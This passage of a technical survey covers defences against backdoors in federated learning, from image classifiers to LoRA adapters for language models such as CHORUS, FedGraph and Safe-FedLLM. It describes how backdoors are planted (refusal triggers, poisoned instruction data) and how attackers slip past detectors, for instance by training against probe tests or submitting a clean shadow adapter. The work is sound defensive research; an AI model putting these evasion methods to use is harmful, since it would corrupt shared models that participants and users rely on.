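Testing only the whole trigger can therefore give a misleading result. Suppose a defence reduces the whole trigger's success rate from 90% to 5%, but one piece still works 70% of the time. The defence would appear successful, although the attacker could use that piece alone. None of the 15 later papers tested for this. A trigger with four pieces has only 15 combinations, so a researcher who planted the backdoor can easily test them all and report the highest success rate.

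Lian and colleagues repaired backdoored models after training and found none that stopped responding to the whole trigger but still responded to a piece of it at least half the time. They tested only three repair methods, so this doesn't show that other defences avoid the problem.

### Tracing a backdoor after it appears

Someone may eventually notice a suspicious mistake, such as a striped car labelled "bird". That triggered input gives the inspector an estimate of the backdoor's direction, which they lacked during training.

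Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, use this idea in a method called FLForensics. During training, the coordinator stores the shared model and the individual updates from some rounds. After someone finds a triggered input x with the attacker's label y, it calculates an influence score for each participant:

$$s_i=-\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^{\top}g_{i,t}$$

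Here $w_t$ is the shared model in round t, $g_{i,t}$ is participant i's update in that round, $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and ℓ is the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's answer. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that makes this answer less likely, so a participant whose updates moved the model the opposite way gets a positive score. Because the sum covers many rounds, it can identify a participant whose individual updates all looked normal.

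An honest birdwatcher could also have a high score, because learning from many photographs of birds can make the model more likely to answer "bird" in general. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, using a random input with the same label. The birdwatcher should score highly on both inputs, and the attacker only on the triggered one. Clustering then separates the two groups.

Jia and colleagues report accurate tracing on five data sets, including against attackers who adapted to the method. The method can't prevent the first harmful mistake, and it needs an input confirmed to contain the trigger. It also needs individual updates, so it doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation.

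### Poisoned data held by honest participants

All these methods assume that the backdoor comes from malicious participants. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, study the case where every participant is honest but some of their data is poisoned. Instruction tuning trains a language model on examples of requests and good responses. Participants may take these examples from public collections or crowd workers, and an outsider can add poisoned examples to those sources without joining the training.

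The experiments used ten participants with similar data and two language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. The participants trained on question-answering data for 100 rounds, updating only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. The trigger was either an ordinary English word or a meaningless string.

When 2% of every participant's examples were poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 70%. It levelled off near 95% once the share reached 6%. At 10%, it ranged from 93% to 99.5%, depending on the model, data set and trigger. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed as the share of poisoned data rose. With 10% of the data overall poisoned, the success rate was less than 1% when one participant in ten was affected and more than 60% when four in ten were.

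Existing defences had mixed results against this threat in Zhao and colleagues' tests, although the paper calls them fundamentally ineffective. Krum and FreqFed, a detector that looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept attack success close to zero when fewer than half of the participants were affected, but failed when the majority were. With FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a robust aggregation rule, attack success rose even when affected participants were a minority.

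The million-parameter example shows why a majority matters. If all ten participants have a little poisoned data and each update contains 3s, the average shifts as far as it did with a single change of 30s, but no update stands out. Krum would select one of the ten updates, all of which contain the change. The median would also shift by 3s, because every value has shifted by that amount.

To track the backdoor during training, Zhao and colleagues estimate its direction from the difference between the average affected update and the average clean one. They then divide the squared length of the combined update along this direction by the squared length of the rest. If the combined update has a length of 10 and its part along the backdoor direction has a length of 6, the ratio is 36/64, or 0.56. In their experiments, this ratio rose quickly and then declined, because the affected updates started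 to look like clean ones once the model had learned the backdoor. A coordinator can't use this ratio to detect a backdoor, because calculating it requires knowing which participants have poisoned data.

Jia and colleagues point out that FLDetector can't catch participants who train on poisoned data but otherwise follow the procedure. FLForensics could trace the model's mistake to participants with poisoned data, but if every participant had some, their scores would probably be too similar to form separate groups.

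Even a perfect list of affected participants would help only a little. Excluding them would also discard their correct examples, and if everyone were affected, nobody would be left to train the model. New participants who used the same public collection would bring the backdoor back. The participants have to remove the poisoned examples themselves, because only they can see the data.

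## Testing what a submitted model does

An inspector who can't see a participant's data can still run the model trained on it. The inspector can add the participant's update to a copy of the shared model, then check the resulting model's answers on familiar images or search for inputs that make it fail. A hidden change like the one in the million-parameter example may be too small to notice among the parameters, but it is useful to an attacker only if it changes some of the model's answers.

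The tester still has to find those answers. Cars with racing stripes are so rare in CIFAR-10 that a random sample of 1,000 images has only about a 30% chance of including one. Ten testers with 1,000 images each would probably have several between them, but each tester would take a single extra mistake for an ordinary error.

### Letting participants vote on the combined model

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses participants as testers. After each round, the coordinator sends the combined model to a randomly chosen group of them. Each tester measures the new model's error rate for each class on the tester's own labelled data and compares it with the previous model's. Suppose a tester has 50 photographs of cars. The old model mislabels 5 and the new one 9, so the error rate for cars rises from 10% to 18%. If recent rounds never changed that rate by more than 4 percentage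 points, the tester votes to reject the new model. If enough testers vote to reject it, the coordinator keeps the old one.

The testers don't need triggered images. Andreina and colleagues expect a backdoor to cause some extra mistakes on ordinary images, and an attacker who doesn't know the testers' data can't easily prevent them. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and images of handwriting, the triggers were natural features, and no tester held an image that contained one. They report detecting up to 100% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 5%. The detection rate stayed high against attackers who knew the method and used their own data to adjust their updates. An attacker whose data closely resembled the testers' would have a better chance of avoiding detection.

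These rates count rounds instead of individual updates. In the Reddit experiment, about one round in 100 contained an attack. Over 1,000 such rounds, a detector with a 100% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would reject all 10 attacked rounds and about 50 clean ones.

BaFFLe works with secure aggregation because the testers need only the combined model, but this also means they can't tell who caused a rejection. In the earlier example with 10 attackers among 100 participants, two-thirds of rounds contained a malicious update. A perfect detector would discard all of those rounds, including the honest participants' updates, and the attackers could take part again after each rejection.

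Malicious participants can also become testers. Andreina and colleagues assume an honest majority in every round, but the number of votes needed to reject a model still matters. Suppose three of ten testers are malicious and always vote wrongly, while each of the seven honest testers independently rejects 80% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones.

| Votes needed to reject | Clean models rejected | Backdoored models rejected |
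|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 97% |
| 5 | 4% | 85% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 58% |

In practice, testers all judge the same model, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If hardly any of them have images of the class that the backdoor affects, they may all miss the backdoor.

### Comparing hidden activations

*CrowdGuard* (2022) gives testers the individual models before aggregation, so it can identify which ones to exclude. Each tester runs the models on its own data and examines the outputs of their hidden layers, which lie between the input and the final answer.

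Two models can give the same answer while their hidden layers behave differently. Suppose that for one photograph of a car, three neurons have the values (2, 1, 0) in the old model, (2.1, 1.2, 0) after an honest update and (2, 1, 3) after a malicious one. All three models might answer "car", but only the malicious update activates the third neuron. CrowdGuard measures such changes in each layer and uses significance tests to decide which models are poisoned. It also limits the influence of malicious testers, who could run the test on manipulated data.

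The comparison can work only if ordinary images partly activate the backdoor or if training the backdoor has changed how the network processes those images. An honest participant with rare data may also train a model that uses neurons other participants' models don't.

Sending individual models to other participants can expose the data of the models' owners. CrowdGuard therefore runs the tests in secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor whose contents the device's owner can't read. Every tester needs hardware with such an enclave. If 100 participants all tested one another's models, they would run about 10,000 tests per round, compared with 100 if each tested only the combined model.

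### Planting an indicator task

BackdoorIndicator, which Songze Li and Yanbo Dai published in 2024, lets the coordinator test submitted models without using other participants as testers. The coordinator first trains the shared model on an extra task, using images unrelated to the main task. For example, it might teach a model that recognises animals and vehicles to label certain pictures of handwriting as "bird". Honest participants never see those pictures, so their training tends to erase what the model learned from them. Training a backdoor with the same target label tends to preserve what it learned, because both tasks teach the model to give unusual inputs that label.

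When the participants return their models, the coordinator tests each one on the planted pictures. If most models now classify 30% of these pictures as birds and one still classifies 90% that way, the coordinator flags that model. The coordinator doesn't need to know the trigger or have clean data for the main task, but it needs access to each model separately.

Training on a natural trigger such as green cars may do less to preserve the planted task than training on a pixel patch, because green cars are less unusual. An honest participant whose photographs are mostly birds might also preserve the task. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, add that planted triggers are poorly suited to networks without a coordinator, because the method either needs a central authority or reveals the planted trigger to the attackers.

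### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method by Bolun Wang, Yuanshun Yao and others, searches for the trigger. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any image to that class. A model without a backdoor should need a large patch before it labels every car, ship and dog a bird, but a backdoored model may need only a few pixels.

For a target class y, the search solves

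$$\min_{m,p}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,y\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

Here X is a set of clean images, f is the model and p is the pattern to insert. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel that sets how much of the original pixel the pattern replaces. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The loss ℓ is low when the model answers y, and $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask values, which measures the patch's size. A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the patch small.

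Suppose the search produces these patch sizes for the ten CIFAR-10 classes: 10, 50, 55, 57, 59, 61, 62, 65, 68 and 72. The median is 60, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 5. The anomaly score uses the same formula as FedMAST. For the smallest patch, it is

$$\frac{|10-60|}{1.4826\times 5}\approx 6.7$$

The usual threshold is 2, and only unusually small patches count as suspicious. The next smallest patch, of size 50, scores 1.3, so the tester would flag only the class with the patch of size 10.

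A score of 6.7 means that one class has an unusually easy shortcut. The shortcut may be an innocent weakness in the model, especially if it was trained on few examples of some classes. A low score doesn't rule out a backdoor, since one with a trigger of size 58 would score only 0.3. If five of the ten classes had backdoors with patches of size 10 and the other five had patches of around 60, each backdoored class would score about 0.7, because small patches would no longer be unusual.

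The search can also miss natural triggers, such as green cars. The color isn't confined to a small patch in a fixed place, so the tester may find no such patch that reproduces the backdoor. Text causes a different problem because words can't change gradually the way pixel values can.

Neural Cleanse was designed to inspect a finished model. A coordinator who used it on 100 updates to a ten-class model would have to run 1,000 searches before each aggregation, one for each class in each update. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) consider reconstructing triggers this way impractical for federated learning because it requires too much computation. In FLIP, honest participants reconstruct triggers for the model they receive and train it to answer correctly when those triggers are present. This weakens a backdoor but doesn't identify who planted it.

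### Neighbours that compare their triggers

Biswas and colleagues adapted trigger reconstruction to networks without a coordinator. Their detector, ARGUS, first has each participant search every model it receives from a neighbour for a possible trigger. To save time, the search starts from a gradient:

$$g_y(x)=\nabla_x\,[f(x)_y-f(x)_z]$$

where $f(x)_y$ is the model's score for the target class y and $f(x)_z$ its score for the image's true class z. The gradient shows which pixels would move the answer from z towards y. ARGUS averages it over a few images, refines the resulting pattern in three to five steps and flags the model if the pattern changes the answer more than half the time. The test images include at most one from each class.

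This search on its own produces many false alarms. A model trained mostly on images of birds tends to answer "bird", so a tester can easily find a pattern that makes it give that label. Ye and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which every honest participant has images of only one class and an attacker also teaches its model to give one label. They found no clear difference between the behaviour of the honest models and the attacker's. In Biswas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, two of 16 participants were malicious, but the search alone rejected 82% of all updates when the data was very uneven.

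ARGUS therefore collects the results of the sender's other neighbours, who tested the same model. If the model has a real backdoor, the triggers they reconstructed should resemble one another. False triggers should differ, because they depend on each tester's own images. ARGUS keeps the strongest 5% of pixels in each trigger and compares the triggers using a standard measure of structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. For CIFAR-10, the threshold is 0.42. The researchers chose it by simulating 10,000 pairs of smooth random patterns, only 1% of which had a similarity above 0.42.

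In most experiments, a participant rejects a neighbour's update if it finds one matching trigger from another neighbour. After rejecting two updates in a row from the same neighbour, the participant stops accepting that neighbour's updates, and a further rejection within three rounds makes the exclusion permanent.

The main experiments used 16 participants, two of them malicious, and each participant had three neighbours. The handwriting data set has 62 classes, and TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, has 200. The last column gives the accuracy of an ideal defence that is given the attackers' identities.

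| Data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Multi-Krum | Attack success, ARGUS | Accuracy, Multi-Krum | Accuracy, ARGUS | Accuracy, ideal defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | 72.4% | 15.1% | 1.7% | 47.4% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.25 | 78.0% | 17.8% | 6.9% | 41.5% | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Handwriting | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 73.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 46.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% | 43.3% | 48.2% |

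In a CIFAR-10 run with α = 0.5 and a square trigger in the corner of the image, ARGUS detected 82.8% of malicious updates with a false alarm rate of 2.4%, and the attack success rate was 2.9%. With a cross-shaped trigger in the centre, it detected 99.3%, yet the attack success rate was 13.1%. A higher detection rate therefore doesn't guarantee a weaker backdoor, perhaps because the backdoor's strength also depends on which updates get through and when.

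The false alarm rate depended heavily on the data. Across eight trigger shapes, it ranged from 0.7% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.8% to 39.5% on handwriting images. Biswas and colleagues link the difference to their finding that random patterns resemble one another more in the smaller handwriting images. But they had already raised the threshold to allow for this, so that only 1% of simulated pairs would exceed it. With two other neighbours to check, false triggers should rarely have matched.

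One possible explanation is that false triggers on real handwriting are more alike than the simulated ones, since every character is in the middle of the image. Another is that some honest participants absorbed the backdoor before their neighbours excluded the attackers. ARGUS can permanently exclude these participants too. Biswas and colleagues regard this as intentional because the participants' models keep spreading the backdoor. Accuracy on handwriting barely fell, but someone using rejections to identify attackers would accuse many honest participants.

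ARGUS also needs enough honest neighbours to confirm a finding. In a fully connected network of eight participants, four of them malicious, Biswas and colleagues required three confirmations. The false alarm rate was zero, but the detection rate fell to 16.4% and the attack success rate rose to 26%. On a ring with two attackers next to each other, the two honest participants beside them had no honest witness. The attack succeeded 48.5% of the time on their models, compared with an average of 5.7% for the other honest participants.

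The attackers in the main experiments ignored the updates they received, which preserved their backdoor but made their models drift away from the others. This probably helped Multi-Krum, which filters out distant updates. The researchers also tested attackers who moved the trigger every round. The detection rate fell to 72.9%, but the attack success rate was only 1.7%, partly because moving the trigger weakened the backdoor. They didn't test natural triggers, which the method isn't designed to find.

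### Auditing with private probes

Pan and Tang also study networks without a coordinator. Their auditors feed each model private test inputs, called probes, and look for three kinds of unusual behaviour instead of trying to reconstruct a trigger.

The first is confidence about meaningless input. An honest model should be unsure how to classify random noise or a nonsensical string of words, while a backdoored one may favour the attacker's target. The score for a probe is

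$$C_{\max}\,(1-H_{\text{norm}})$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the highest probability that the model gives any class. $H_{\text{norm}}$ is its uncertainty, measured by entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1. With five classes, a model that gives each a probability of 20% scores 0. A model that gives one class 90% and the others 2.5% each scores 0.64. The auditor uses the highest score over all the probes.

The second test adds a little noise to the values inside the network and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. To pass the first test, an attacker might train a model to be unsure about all noise, but this may make its predictions unusually sensitive to small changes. The third test looks for a few neurons with much larger activations than the rest, since a backdoor may depend on them.

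For each test, the auditor measures how far a neighbour's score is from the median, in units of the MAD. It adds the three distances and converts their sum Z into a reward of $e^{-Z}$. The neighbour's trust score starts at 0.5 and is a running average of these rewards. The auditor uses the neighbour's model only while the trust score stays above 0.4.

This formula can penalise honest participants. By the definition of the MAD, at least half of the neighbours are at least one MAD from the median on each test, even if nobody is malicious. A neighbour exactly one MAD away on all three tests has a Z of 3 and receives a reward of 0.05. If each new reward counted for 10% of the running average, the neighbour's trust score would fall below 0.4 after three such audits. Scores far below the median also count against a neighbour, even when they indicate less suspicious behaviour.

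Pan and Tang report only accuracy and attack success, not detection or false alarm rates, so it is unclear how often this happens. They simulated 20 participants, four of whom were auditors in well-connected positions, and ran each experiment three times. The table shows the averages when 30% of participants were malicious.

| Task and network | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLAME | Attack success, auditing | Accuracy, FLAME | Accuracy, auditing |
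|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text, a few large hubs | 59.4% | 12.1% | 9.9% | 62.1% | 70.7% |
| Medical text, equal numbers of links | 75.4% | 7.1% | 19.3% | 62.3% | 68.8% |
| Traffic signs, a few large hubs | 59.9% | 9.9% | 4.1% | 73.7% | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs, equal numbers of links | 72.6% | 13.7% | 5.0% | 72.8% | 85.7% |

The results depend on how participants weighted each other's models and where the auditors were placed, as well as on the three tests. Participants who weren't auditors gave models from neighbouring auditors a weight of 0.45 and those from other neighbours 0.05, which limited the attackers' influence whether or not an auditor detected them. On medical text in the network with large hubs, attack success was 28.8% with randomly placed auditors and 9.9% with strategically placed ones. Pan and Tang also warn that when participants' data differs enough, the tests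 can no longer distinguish honest participants' models from attackers' models.

### Requirements and blind spots

The table compares the methods that judge whether a model contains a backdoor.

| Method | Models tested | Data needed | Honesty assumed | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaFFLe | Combined model | Testers' labelled data | Most participants in a round | Backdoors that don't change ordinary errors |
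| CrowdGuard | Individual models | Testers' own data | Enough testers to outweigh false votes | Backdoors that ordinary images don't reveal |
| BackdoorIndicator | Individual models | Unrelated images | The coordinator | Backdoors that don't preserve the planted task |
| Neural Cleanse | Any one model | A few clean images | The tester | Natural or large triggers, many target classes |
| ARGUS | Neighbours' models | Up to one image per class | Enough neighbours to confirm a finding | Natural triggers, attackers without honest witnesses |
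| Active auditing | Neighbours' models | Artificial probes and a few clean inputs | Auditors and most of their neighbours | Backdoors that the probes don't disturb |

### Is behaviour a better signal than parameters?

The comparison between ARGUS and Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 is good evidence that testing a model's behaviour can help. Against the same attackers, ARGUS let through a much weaker backdoor and kept more accuracy. But Multi-Krum stopped the attack just as well as ARGUS on handwriting and TinyImageNet. In one of the two text experiments, FLAME kept attack success lower than active auditing did, although FLAME's accuracy was 6.5 points lower.

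Testing behaviour also takes more computation. ARGUS made each training round 3.7 times longer on handwriting and nine times longer on TinyImageNet, mainly because it searches for a trigger for every class. The participants in these experiments trained little in each round, so the relative increase would be smaller if they trained for longer. Sending the triggers to neighbours required almost no extra data.

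The privacy lost through testing depends on who could already see the models. In a network without a coordinator, neighbours already receive one another's models, so testing exposes no additional ones. A coordinator that uses secure aggregation would have to give up that protection to run BackdoorIndicator or search each participant's model for triggers. BaFFLe avoids this by testing only the combined model, and it is the only one of these methods with results reported here for natural triggers. But when it finds a backdoor, it has to discard the whole round and does not identify the attacker.

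## Inspecting adapters for language models

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on image classifiers with a few million parameters, while language models often have billions. Participants who train a language model together usually leave the model unchanged and exchange only the small adapters added to it. Hospitals, for instance, could adapt a shared model to clinical notes this way without pooling the notes or sending each other full copies of the model.

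### What an adapter contains

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA keeps a matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where the rank r is a small number such as 8. A full update to $W_0$ would contain 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, the adapter contains 65,536, about 0.4% as many. The α in the formula is a fixed scaling factor, unrelated to the α that describes heterogeneous data.

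An inspector has fewer numbers to examine in an adapter than in a full model, but there can still be millions. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained about 17 million adapter weights for a model with 6.7 billion parameters. That adapter is six times the size of the entire image model in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, so a small change spread evenly over it could be as hard to notice as the one in the million-parameter example.

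Different values of B and A can also produce the same weight change. Doubling every value in B and halving every value in A leaves their product BA unchanged, so two adapters that behave identically can look different to a detector that examines B and A separately. Multiplying the matrices before comparing adapters avoids this problem.

Many systems combine adapters by averaging their Bs and As separately, so the combined change can differ from the average of the changes that an inspector could measure in the individual adapters. Suppose that B and A are single numbers, both equal to 1 in one adapter and both equal to 3 in another. The products are 1 and 9, which average 5, but averaging the Bs and As separately gives 2 × 2 = 4.

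### Triggers and refusals in text

A text trigger can be a rare word, a whole sentence or a writing style. The pixel-by-pixel searches of Neural Cleanse and ARGUS don't work on words. TITH, a method by Blake Bullwinkel and others, instead looks for pieces of the trigger that a backdoored model may leak into its ordinary output. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter with a long trigger, which should have made such leaks more likely. The backdoor worked every time, but the trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of output.

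The attacker's target behaviour can also be hard to recognise. When an image model labels a car "bird", the mistake is obvious. A language model with a backdoor might refuse any request that contains a certain word, but safety-trained models without backdoors also refuse harmful requests, and sometimes harmless ones by mistake. An inspector can't tell from a single refusal whether a backdoor caused it.

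### Testing whether an adapter has learned to refuse

Biswas and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ARGUS, built CHORUS to detect refusal backdoors in networks without a coordinator. In their experiments, 16 participants, one of them malicious, each exchanged adapters with three neighbours for 24 rounds. The experiments used two language models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen3-8B, and two datasets of requests and answers, Alpaca and Dolly-15k. The researchers divided the types of task very unevenly among participants (α = 0.1), but some examples went to several participants, so their data differed less than this value suggests.

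Without a defence, honest participants' models behaved nearly normally for the first 12 rounds with Llama-2 and Alpaca. The attack success rate then rose sharply, reaching 78% for the worst-affected honest participant. None of the honest participants had trained on a poisoned example. They picked up the backdoor from their neighbours' adapters and passed it on, so a defence has to stop it in the early rounds.

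The first test in CHORUS uses the fact that language models tend to imitate examples in a prompt. Each receiver of an adapter builds 30 prompts from its own private data. Each prompt contains two ordinary requests with helpful answers, then a request that includes a probe word, such as "Placid", followed by a refusal. It ends with a new request that includes the same word, for the model to answer. A model with a backdoored adapter that causes refusals copies the refusal much more readily than one with a clean adapter. The receiver flags the adapter if the model refuses more than 25% of the new requests.

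The probe word doesn't need to match the attacker's trigger. Biswas and colleagues tried six words, and even "the" worked. With uneven data, the malicious adapter refused 30% of requests containing "the", while a clean one refused none.

The participants who received the same adapter then compare scores and reject the adapter if more than half of the scores are above 25%. If three neighbours measure 47%, 33% and 20%, all three reject it, including the one that measured 20%. Malicious neighbours can report false scores, so CHORUS assumes that most of each participant's neighbours are honest.

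This test weakens as training continues. The malicious adapter's average score peaked at 93% in round 3 and fell to 47% by round 24. Biswas and colleagues think that once an adapter has memorised the link between the trigger and the refusal, another example affects it less.

The second test uses this resistance to examples as the warning sign. The receiver repeats the prompts with a helpful answer in place of the refusal, so any refusal the model still gives must come from what it learned in training. The receiver collects phrases that keep recurring in the output and pools them with those found by the sender's other neighbours. For each of up to four phrases, it then calculates

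$$\Delta(\theta,y)=\text{average of }\big[\ell_\theta(y\mid\text{with})-\ell_\theta(y\mid\text{without})\big]$$

Here θ is the adapter, y is the phrase, and ℓ is the phrase's log-probability divided by its number of tokens (words or parts of words). The formula compares prompts that show the phrase as an example answer with prompts that don't.

In one case, the receiver's own adapter had a Δ of 1.07 when shown the attacker's refusal as an example, so each token of the refusal became about 2.9 times as likely on average ($e^{1.07} \approx 2.9$). The sender's malicious adapter had a Δ of −0.08, because the refusal was already likely without the example. The receiver divides the sender's Δ by the receiver's Δ and rejects any adapter with a ratio below 0.1. Here the ratio is −0.07, so the receiver rejects the adapter.

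Every adapter has learned common openings such as "Here is the", so the receiver ignores phrases that barely affect its own adapter. In runs with one to three attackers, malicious adapters had ratios of at most 0.024 and honest adapters had ratios of at least 0.110. The threshold separates the two groups, but it is so close to the lowest honest ratio that an unusual honest adapter could fail.

CHORUS rejects an adapter that fails either test. With Llama-2 and Alpaca, the refusal test alone missed 10% of malicious updates and the phrase test alone missed 8%, but together they missed none. The phrase test was weakest in the first rounds, when it had collected few phrases, and the refusal test was weakest in the last rounds. Attacks succeeded about 2% of the time whether the participants used one test or both, so the missed updates did little damage in these runs.

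### How CHORUS compares with AlignIns

Biswas and colleagues compared CHORUS with AlignIns, which checks the directions and signs of updates. The attack success rates below are averages for the attacker's three neighbours over the last three rounds.

| Model and data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AlignIns | Attack success, CHORUS | Detection rate, AlignIns | Detection rate, CHORUS | False alarm rate, AlignIns | False alarm rate, CHORUS |
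|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 48.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% | 75.0% | 100% | 37.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-2, Dolly-15k | 53.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 92.1% | 100% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 96.8% | 100% | 35.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly-15k | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 96.3% | 100% | 35.7% | 4.7% |

With CHORUS, attack success stayed within 0.6 percentage points of an ideal defence that knew the attacker's identity. At the largest gap, the model refused in 12 of 540 answers with CHORUS and 9 with the ideal defence, so most of the remaining refusals were probably ordinary ones.

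A fairer test might have favoured AlignIns more. The method is designed for a coordinator that sees every update, so Biswas and colleagues had to adapt it to participants who receive only three. Their version rejects an adapter whose score is more than one standard deviation from the median. The most distant of three scores is always at least that far away, so a participant rejects a neighbour's adapter in almost every round, even if all are honest. Rejecting one adapter in three would give a false alarm rate of 33%, close to the measured 34% to 37%. A looser threshold might have worked better, but more data didn't help. When the researchers calculated the sign scores from all 16 updates, AlignIns still flagged 48% of honest adapters in the first round.

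The poor result for attack success comes from one of the three runs with Llama-2 and Alpaca. In that run, an honest participant's model became fully backdoored. In the other three settings, AlignIns kept attack success about as low as CHORUS did. CHORUS's clearest advantage is that it rejected far fewer honest adapters.

### What CHORUS can miss

CHORUS is built for refusal backdoors. Its first test checks for any of 18 phrases, such as "I cannot", and would be unlikely to detect a backdoor that makes a model recommend a product or insert a harmful link. The second test might find other memorised phrases, but Biswas and colleagues tested only refusals. If the backdoor's wording varied between answers, there might be no fixed phrase to find.

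In another experiment, the attacker knew the probe words and trained its adapter to pass the refusal test. By round 15 the adapter refused at most 17% of the new requests, so that test alone would have accepted it. The second test still rejected the adapter, but the attacker hadn't trained against that test.

CHORUS also detected every malicious update when there were two or three attackers, but each honest participant still had only one malicious neighbour. The researchers ran these tests and the adaptive-attacker test only once each, compared with three times for the main experiments.

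### Looking for accomplices in the weights

Chen and colleagues designed FedGraph for a coordinator that sees every adapter. Like FoolsGold, it is based on the assumption that attackers with a shared goal submit unusually similar updates, but it uses the whole pattern of similarities instead of each participant's closest match.

The coordinator links two participants if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It then describes each participant with three numbers:

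- how many links it has
- how often it lies on the shortest path between two others
- how close it is to everyone else along the links

A clustering method finds the group that contains more than half of the participants, and the coordinator discards the updates outside it. In one example with ten participants, the four attackers were all linked to each other. The six honest participants formed the majority group because they were alike in having no links.

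The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with ten participants who all took part in every round. Chen and colleagues report a detection rate of 95.5%, which they call "detection accuracy", and a false alarm rate of 2.33%. Both figures are averages over five trigger designs, from tests with Llama-2 in which the backdoor produced hostile answers. In the same tests, FLAME detected 16% of malicious updates and flagged 50% of honest ones. One possible reason is that the four malicious updates were similar and became the core of the majority cluster, which FLAME keeps.

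FedGraph's results were much worse with fewer attackers. The ranges cover the five trigger designs.

| Malicious participants out of 10 | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | 8–14% |
| 2 | 80–90% | 3–13% |
| 3 | 17–80% | 4–10% |
| 4 | 93–100% | 0–5% |

Like FoolsGold, FedGraph has trouble with a lone attacker, and in that setting it flagged about three honest updates for every malicious one. Chen and colleagues point out that a lone attacker's average attack success rate against plain averaging was only about 10%.

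The claim that FedGraph consistently reduces attack success below 10% doesn't match all of the reported results. When the backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a sentence, attacks still succeeded 29% to 50% of the time. But the model gave the attacker's answer about as often without the trigger, so these figures probably reflect ordinary errors more than a surviving backdoor.

The comparison of ordinary performance is unreliable. It uses perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Perplexity was 353 with FedGraph and more than 255,000 with plain averaging. Even a model that chose tokens completely at random would score about 152,000 or less, depending on the size of its vocabulary, so something may have gone wrong in the training or the measurement.

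### Training a classifier on adapter weights

Safe-FedLLM also reads the weights, but it can judge a participant without comparing it to others. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, train a classifier in advance on adapter updates that they have labelled as honest or malicious. It uses only the changes to the B matrices in the model's first layer, rescaled to a total length of 1. For a list of changes x, the estimated probability that the update is malicious is

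$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cdot x+c)}}$$

where the weights a and the constant c come from the labelled examples. The classifier flags an update if s is at least 0.8.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Of the ten participants, 20% to 50% were malicious, and three took part in each round. With Llama-3.1, the version that inspects each participant's final update detected every malicious one, with false alarm rates of 3% to 17%. In the most accurate version, each participant trains a second "shadow" adapter used only for inspection. This version detected at least 99% of malicious updates, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

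These attackers trained on harmful requests and answers, which made the whole model less safe, rather than planting hidden triggers. An adapter that gives harmful answers to everyone may differ more from benign adapters than one that does so only when the input contains a rare word. The classifier was also trained on other examples from the same datasets, so the tests don't show how well it would recognise an unfamiliar kind of attack.

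A more basic weakness is that the shadow adapter never enters the shared model, and the paper describes no check that a participant trains both adapters on the same data. A dishonest participant could therefore train a clean shadow adapter and submit a backdoored adapter for aggregation.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. All participants must start their adapters from the same weights the researchers used when training the classifier. A classifier trained for one language model may work poorly on another. The versions without a shadow adapter become less accurate as the shared model changes, so they stop updating their judgements after 20 rounds.

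### Filtering the data before training

Neither FedGraph nor CHORUS solves the problem of poisoned data held by honest participants. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the participants filter their own data before the first round.

Poisoned examples teach a model to give the same response to many different requests, so they tend to affect its weights in similar ways. For each training example, a participant calculates the gradient for a small part of the adapter in the last layer. A discrete cosine transform then rewrites the gradient as a mixture of smooth and rapidly varying patterns, in which poisoned examples are easier to separate from clean ones. The participants and the coordinator use the results in three steps:

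1. Each participant groups its examples by these patterns and sends the coordinator the centre of its largest group, but none of the examples.
2. The coordinator groups the centres, calculates the average of the largest group and sends it back.
3. Each participant adds this shared centre to its data, groups the examples again and keeps those in the same group as the centre.

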